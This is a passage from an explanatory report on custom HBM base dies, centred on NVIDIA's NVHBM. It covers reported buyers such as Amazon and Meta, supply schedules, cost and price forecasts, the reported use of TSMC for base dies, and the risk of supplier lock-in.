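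NVIDIA may begin earlier. A year before the announcement, the Commercial Times reported that NVIDIA was developing its own 3-nanometre base die, with small-scale trial production due in the second half of 2027. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (2025) adds the firm's own forecast that NVIDIA would use standard HBM4E from SK hynix in the first half of 2027, then move to custom HBM4E between the second half of 2027 and 2028. NVHBM has since confirmed that NVIDIA is designing for the base die, but has not confirmed those dates.

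### Amazon and MediaTek

Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, will be the first company to work with NVIDIA on NVHBM. Its vice president, Nafea Bshara, looked forward to a collaboration that would "benefit future AWS infrastructure designs", but did not commit to a product. NVIDIA also said that Annapurna would support NVLink Fusion starting with Trainium4, its next AI accelerator. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* has a headline that puts Trainium4 "first in line" for NVHBM, but the article connects that chip only with NVLink Fusion. Trainium4 could still use NVHBM, since Amazon has not specified which chip will use the memory, as Amir (2026) notes in *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

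If Amazon adopts NVHBM, it may buy the stacks itself. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon already buys HBM directly instead of through the firms that help design its chips, which lowers its costs.

MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, became one of the first NVLink Fusion partners in 2025. The partnership lets it design accelerators that connect to NVIDIA's racks. But the programme also covers networking, processors and server hardware, which partners can use without NVHBM. NVIDIA did not mention MediaTek when it announced NVHBM.

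### Other reported buyers

For the remaining companies, the evidence comes mainly from unnamed industry sources, often in Korean newspapers.

| Buyer | Company statements | Press and analyst reports |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NVHBM technology in future GPUs; custom HBM in Feynman | SK hynix and Samsung among its suppliers |
| Amazon | Annapurna Labs to work on NVHBM; no chip named | Samsung wants it as a customer |
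| Broadcom | broad memory and foundry agreement with Samsung | SK hynix customer; talks with Samsung (both 2025) |
| Meta | none known | Samsung developing its HBM4E, with a 2 nm base die |
| AMD | none known | Samsung to make its base dies in Texas |
| Google | none known | SK hynix to use 3 nm base dies for its TPU accelerators; Samsung project |
| OpenAI | none known | working on custom HBM (2025); Samsung wants it as a customer |
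| Microsoft | none known | SK hynix customer (2025) |

The most specific report concerns Meta. In November 2026, the Korean outlet The Bell reported that Samsung was developing an HBM4E stack with Meta's own functions in the base die, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production*. The Bell expects early custom base dies to include a memory controller and a D2D link, as in NVHBM. An earlier rumour in TweakTown's *Samsung working on 'custom HBM4' solutions for Meta and Microsoft* put mass production of custom HBM4 at the end of 2025, but Samsung's standard HBM4 did not enter mass production until February 2026.

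Samsung's reported plan to make base dies for AMD depends on a factory it has not announced. *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies* (Wang, 2026) describes a Korean report that AMD's base dies would account for most of the planned output at a second plant in Taylor, Texas. Samsung has not confirmed the orders. Days earlier, it had said only that it was considering more factories, without giving a location or schedule. The report concerns HBM base dies generally, so it doesn't prove that AMD's are custom, though The Bell counts AMD among Samsung's custom HBM customers.

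In July 2026, Broadcom and Samsung signed a memorandum for over $200 billion of cooperation in memory and foundry work through 2030, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥*. The agreement covers much more than HBM. Samsung will supply HBM, which could be standard or custom, for Broadcom's next accelerators. Broadcom also helps design Google's TPUs and Meta's accelerators, so reports that name Broadcom, Google and Meta separately may partly describe the same chips.

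TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Moves Custom HBM Logic Die to 2nm Foundry Process* (2026) lists OpenAI, Amazon, NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom among the companies that Samsung plans to approach. The list is evidence of Samsung's sales plans but not of orders. In 2025, Patel and colleagues named OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD among the companies working on custom HBM.

### The 2024 forecasts and the schedule now

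In the interview Marvell published in December 2024, Samsung vice president In Dong Kim expected custom HBM to make up most of the market "towards the '27-28 time frame". SK hynix's Kang expected it to become mainstream around 2029, reasoning that a new DRAM product usually takes one or two years after launch to do so.

Two years later, suppliers have shipped HBM4E samples, starting with Samsung (2026) in late May, but are still preparing custom versions. The Elec expected all three memory makers to finish their custom HBM4E designs around the middle of 2026. Making and stacking the dies then takes several more months, which fits Samsung's February plan to deliver its first custom samples in 2027. The same plan scheduled HBM4E samples for the second half of 2026, so Samsung shipped them slightly early.

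Samsung intends to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027, between 7 and 13 months after its first samples. If custom HBM takes equally long, samples delivered during 2027 would lead to mass production between about August 2027 and January 2029. Sales could then grow quickly, as they did for HBM4, which entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026 and made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third. Custom HBM therefore probably cannot make up a majority of HBM sales in 2027, but it could in 2028 if the largest buyers switch early.

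NVIDIA's timing matters most, because Patel and colleagues expected it to account for most HBM demand in 2027. If NVIDIA moves its main GPUs to custom HBM in late 2027, as TrendForce forecast, Samsung's prediction could come true in 2028. If it waits for its Feynman GPUs, SK hynix's date of 2029 is more likely.

Samsung has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). SK hynix has agreed on volumes and prices for its 2027 HBM and describes its DRAM and HBM output as effectively sold out through 2029 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Neither company has said how much of this HBM will be custom.

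## How custom base dies affect memory supply and vendor lock-in

Memory makers are adopting custom base dies during a shortage, and they have already promised much of their future output to customers. A finished stack needs core dies from a DRAM factory, a base die, and time on the machines that stack and test the chips. Through HBM3E, a memory maker could supply all three itself. SK hynix now buys its base dies from TSMC, Micron plans to do so for HBM4E, and Samsung may have to do so for NVIDIA.

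### The scarcest input sets output

For 12-high stacks, the number a memory maker can finish is

stacks = the smallest of (core dies ÷ 12, base dies, stacking capacity)

Suppose a memory maker has 12 million working core dies, 900,000 base dies and the capacity to assemble 950,000 stacks of 12 core dies each. It can finish only 900,000 stacks, which leaves 1.2 million core dies waiting for base dies. With standard HBM, the finished stacks can go to any customer. If two customers have their own base dies, the maker can run short of base dies for one while it has spares for the other.

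DRAM wafers are scarce partly because HBM uses so many of them. It needs three to four times as many as ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026), an account of the research firm's presentation in Seoul. At Hot Chips in August, Micron said HBM needs three times as many wafers as DDR5, the usual memory for servers, and that the gap was growing with each generation (Tom's Hardware, *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*). Memory makers also can't simply switch DDR5 lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main bottleneck in that conversion was the tools that make TSVs, and Sean reports that stacking lines are growing far more slowly than prices.

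Advanced foundry wafers are scarce too. *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon* (Chen, 2026) describes a leading-edge market that "has run out of capacity", with Samsung's foundry picking up the overflow. Base dies need few wafers compared with the DRAM stacked on them. At the 121 mm² that two simulation studies assume, about 520 base dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so a million stacks would take roughly 1,900 wafers before allowing for defects. The core dies for 12-high stacks would take around 12 times as many DRAM wafers.

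Custom base dies need a large area of silicon compared with the accelerator. NVIDIA's Rubin has eight stacks and about 1,720 mm² of compute dies, so eight base dies of 121 mm² would add 968 mm², or 56%. If both used the same 3-nanometre process, they would compete for the same wafers, and moving the controller and PHY to the base dies would free only about 135 mm² of the compute dies. Making the accelerator on a newer process than its base dies would avoid that competition.

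### What the base die costs

According to a widely repeated claim, a base die costs three to four times as much as a core die. The claim comes from an August 2026 report by 박 in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, which cites unnamed industry sources. The report compares SK hynix's HBM4 base die, made on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, with SK hynix's own core die, made on its 1b DRAM generation. The figure does not cover custom base dies at 3 nanometres, though the newspaper expects the cost burden to grow with HBM4E.

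A year earlier, industry sources had told the Korean outlet Business Post that TSMC's base dies could make up as much as 20% of SK hynix's HBM4 production costs, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025). The two estimates are compatible. In a 12-high stack, a base die that costs as much as three core dies would account for 3 ÷ (12 + 3), or 20%, of the cost of the dies. If it cost as much as four, its share would be 25%. Stacking, testing and failed stacks add costs that would reduce the base die's share of total production costs.

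Prices are rising by much more than the base die can explain:

| Forecast for 2027 | Price per gigabit | Price of a 36 GB stack | Rise from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts cited by Bloter, August | not given | not given | over 50% |
| UBS, August | not given | not given | about 79% |
| Korea Economic Daily, HBM4, October | $4.51* | $1,300 | 121% |
| TrendForce, all HBM, November | $3.70 | $1,066* | 122% |
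| TrendForce, HBM4, November | $3.00–5.50 | $864–1,584* | not given |

*Calculated from the published price; 36 gigabytes is 288 gigabits.

The August forecasts come from TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet Bloter, and Sean reports the November ones. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) gives the October forecast and a current price of $600. The rise from $600 to $1,300 is 117%, so one of the published figures is probably rounded. Bloter's analysts expect HBM4E to rise in price along with the older generations, but none of these forecasts prices it separately. At TrendForce's HBM4 rates, a 48-gigabyte stack, the size of SK hynix's HBM4E sample, would cost about $1,150 to $2,110.

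If the base die is 20% of production costs, doubling its cost would make a stack 20% more expensive to produce. Most of a 122% price rise must therefore have other causes, mainly the shortage. In May 2025, before DRAM prices surged, TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) forecast a premium of more than 30% for HBM4 because of its larger dies and logic-process base dies. HBM3E's initial premium was about 20%.

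Memory makers set HBM prices once a year, so HBM contract prices lagged behind the rapid rise in ordinary DRAM prices. In the first quarter of 2026, an HBM wafer brought in less revenue, at a lower margin, than a server DDR5 wafer, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026). A memory maker that can earn more from DDR5 has little reason to discount HBM.

### Stacks that fit one platform

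A memory maker can sell a cancelled order of standard HBM to another customer that has qualified the same product. It can't sell a cancelled NVHBM order to a customer whose accelerator uses the JEDEC interface. Counterpoint Research describes the NVHBM connection as a private die-to-die link, so such an accelerator has no matching circuit. Two custom stacks with identical core dies could also be incompatible if their links or controllers differ.

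Some custom stacks would be easier to resell. A stack that keeps the JEDEC interface could work in another accelerator with its extra functions unused, if the original customer allowed the sale. NVHBM stacks could move between NVLink Fusion customers that use the same version, if their contracts permit it.

A cancellation costs a memory maker more after the dies are stacked. Before stacking, it can use the core dies in another product with the same DRAM design and lose only the base dies. By the Herald Business ratio, the base dies account for 20 to 25% of the cost of the dies in a 12-high HBM4 stack. After stacking, the core dies can't be separated from the base die. A memory maker can limit this risk by waiting longer to stack the dies, but it then takes longer to deliver finished stacks.

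Long-term contracts shift the risk to the customer if they require it to take what it ordered. They also make it harder for the memory maker to pass on higher foundry prices, a problem that 박 raises for SK hynix. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who say such contracts are tying up a growing share of the world's DRAM capacity.

TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that large buyers are securing supply years ahead, which leaves less for smaller buyers that can't make the same commitments. Smaller buyers also have to spread the cost of a custom base die over fewer stacks. They can use standard HBM, which memory makers will continue to sell, or share a design such as NVHBM. Sharing a design saves development work but does not by itself secure DRAM wafers.

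### NVIDIA's reported request for TSMC base dies

In October 2026, 郑 relayed reports that NVIDIA had asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use base dies from TSMC's 3-nanometre process for NVHBM. NVIDIA reportedly also asked for core dies made with sixth-generation DRAM technology, which Samsung calls 1c and already uses in HBM4. Shaik (2026) reports in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* that Samsung has agreed. A month earlier, Kwon had described TSMC as an option for Samsung's custom HBM, with no contract yet. Samsung declined to comment on the October reports, and NVIDIA did not name a foundry when it announced NVHBM.

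NVIDIA's plan for a common design would be easier with a single manufacturing process. Engineers lay out a chip for a particular process, and the layout takes up most of the design time. A version for Samsung's 4-nanometre process would require repeating much of that work, then testing that both versions behave alike.

The request changes little for SK hynix and Micron, which already expected to use TSMC for HBM4E. Samsung would lose part of its main sales argument, that one company can supply the memory, base die and packaging. It would still sell the core dies and assemble the stack, but would have to buy the base die from TSMC, its biggest foundry competitor. iNews24, a Korean outlet, adds that AMD and Broadcom might also ask for TSMC's process. Such a request from AMD would conflict with the Korean report that Samsung will make AMD's base dies in Texas.

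In July, Samsung said demand for base dies from customers in the Americas had contributed to its foundry's better results, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). Samsung may still win base-die orders from customers other than NVIDIA, and it plans to use its own 2-nanometre process for HBM5. But its combined offer of memory and foundry services has not always been decisive. Samsung had earlier lost market share to SK hynix, which relied on outside partners, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today.

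The effect on Samsung's costs is uncertain. Business Post said in 2025 that TSMC's prices could make SK hynix's and Micron's HBM more expensive than Samsung's, but Ahmad and colleagues rate Samsung's HBM4 base die as the most expensive of the three. That comparison may change with HBM4E, because Samsung's own product stays at 4 nanometres while SK hynix is expected to move to 3.

If all three memory makers follow the reported request, NVIDIA will have three DRAM suppliers but only one foundry for the base dies. A fault or delay in TSMC's 3-nanometre production could then hold up NVHBM from all three.

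### Intel as a second foundry

According to the same Herald Business report, SK hynix has been considering Intel as a second base-die foundry, possibly starting with HBM4E. Industry observers cited in the report said this could lower costs, give SK hynix more bargaining power with TSMC and make supply more secure. SK hynix told the newspaper that it was not reviewing Intel for HBM4E base dies. Its statement does not rule out using Intel for later generations, but it is not evidence of a deal.

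At Hot Chips, Lee Jae-sik, a vice president at SK hynix's American subsidiary, said the company was comparing Intel's EMIB packaging, which connects chips through small silicon bridges, with TSMC's CoWoS. This doesn't confirm the foundry report, because a stack that works in Intel's packaging can still have a TSMC base die.

Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, questions the assumption that a second foundry would save money. SK hynix would have to pay for another layout and another round of qualification, and would split its orders between two companies. A second foundry could still be worthwhile as insurance. According to Business Post, if Intel succeeded, Samsung and Micron might consider it too.

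TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* says that restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit expansion by Chinese memory makers. They would also need a suitable foundry to make base dies on a logic process, though Micron's HBM4 suggests that a DRAM process can still work for one generation.

### Dependence on memory makers, foundries and designers

A customer that develops its base die with one memory maker can become locked in to that maker's DRAM. The base die has to match the core dies above it, so changing suppliers can cost so much that the customer stays even when it would prefer another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* describes an arrangement in which the accelerator designer's own logic die takes over the base die's functions, including control of the DRAM stack and access for diagnostics. This gives the designer more flexibility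 but requires it to work closely with the DRAM vendor.

NVIDIA's answer to vendor lock-in is NVHBM, a common design that several memory makers will build. If it works as intended, accelerator designers, including NVIDIA, can change memory makers with less qualification work and without changing the accelerator. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design* (2025), industry sources of the Korea Economic Daily saw NVIDIA's base-die project as an attempt to weaken the bargaining power of SK hynix and TSMC. It should weaken SK hynix's more, because a 3-nanometre TSMC base die would leave NVIDIA dependent on that foundry.

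TSMC could become harder to replace if it also stacked the memory. According to a 2024 TrendForce note reproduced by TechPowerUp, this could happen with hybrid bonding, which joins the chips' metal contacts directly, without solder bumps. Stacking whole wafers this way requires base and core dies of the same size. Because TSMC makes both base dies and accelerators, it could take over the stacking from the memory makers. However, poor yields could make wafer stacking uneconomical, according to the same note.

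Counterpoint Research is more concerned with NVIDIA's control over the design. Memory makers would compete to build NVHBM, but its controller, interface and link protocol would come from NVIDIA. A cloud company that develops an accelerator to reduce its dependence on NVIDIA's GPUs could end up relying on NVIDIA for the memory connection, networking and server racks. Weng likewise thinks NVIDIA is trying to define how other companies' AI chips connect to memory and to one another.

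Even if memory suppliers are interchangeable, as NVIDIA claims, a customer can still have only one source for the design that connects the DRAM to the accelerator. How much power that gives NVIDIA depends on the licence terms, which it did not include in its announcement. A customer would need to know whether it can keep buying an older version, whether NVIDIA can restrict who receives stacks during a shortage, and what happens if it leaves NVLink Fusion.

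Customers have fewer independent design partners. Counterpoint Research notes that Marvell has joined NVLink Fusion and that MediaTek will offer the platform to its own customers, backed by $3.5 billion from NVIDIA. It considers Broadcom the only large design house without such a tie, but says Broadcom has no comparable base die. Large customers could still develop one with a memory maker, as Meta is reportedly doing with Samsung.

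Memory makers also stand to lose influence. Yoon Ji-won of KAIST told iNews24 that they still lead most of the work, but could end up focusing on core dies if customers design most of the base die's functions. Even then, they would still make a major part of the stack. By the Herald Business ratio, core dies account for 75 to 80% of the die cost in a 12-high HBM4 stack, and the DRAM shortage currently gives their makers considerable pricing power. The risk is greater in a future surplus, when customers could more easily play interchangeable suppliers against one another.

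SK hynix is trying to keep a role in designing base dies. Its American subsidiary has a team in San Jose that works on them directly with major US customers, according to the Korean outlet NewsPim.

### What a customer would have to redesign

The work needed to leave a supplier depends on which part of the system changes:

| Change | Accelerator | Base die |
|---|---|---|
| Another maker of the same NVHBM design | same design | that maker's version, connected to its own core dies |
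| Another foundry, with the same link | same design | new layout for the other process |
| Another custom design with a different link | new link circuits | new design |
| Standard HBM4E | JEDEC PHY and memory controller | memory maker's standard design |

All of these changes require new qualification tests. Those that alter the accelerator are much harder, because a company can't add a different interface to a finished chip. It would normally have to wait for the next product or pay for a new version of the chip.

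Returning to the JEDEC interface would also use up the space that the custom design had saved. In Yogananda and Li's model, an accelerator with eight stacks would need another 135 mm² of area and 39 mm of shoreline at the standard HBM4 speed. At 13 Gb/s per wire, the extra shoreline would fall to about 24 mm. A designer could include both interfaces from the start, but would lose much of the benefit of custom HBM. Putting the memory interface on a separate chip would confine the redesign to that chip, but would add another connection inside the package.

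Standard HBM4E is a practical alternative for a customer that plans for it early, and at least Samsung and SK hynix are already shipping samples. However, *HBM4 compared to HBM4E*, a June 2026 post by the component supplier Ersa Electronics, said that JEDEC had no unified HBM4E standard yet and that specifications differed between makers. A customer could make it easier to switch suppliers by designing for speeds and features that all of its suppliers support, even if one of them offers a faster stack.

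An open D2D standard such as UCIe would let customers keep a narrow link without depending on one company's design for it. Custom stacks could then be interchangeable, but only if the accelerator and base die also used the same format for memory requests and handled errors in compatible ways. UCIe's fastest links could use more energy than the JEDEC interface. A customer that has already built an accelerator for NVHBM's private link would have to change the chip to switch to UCIe.
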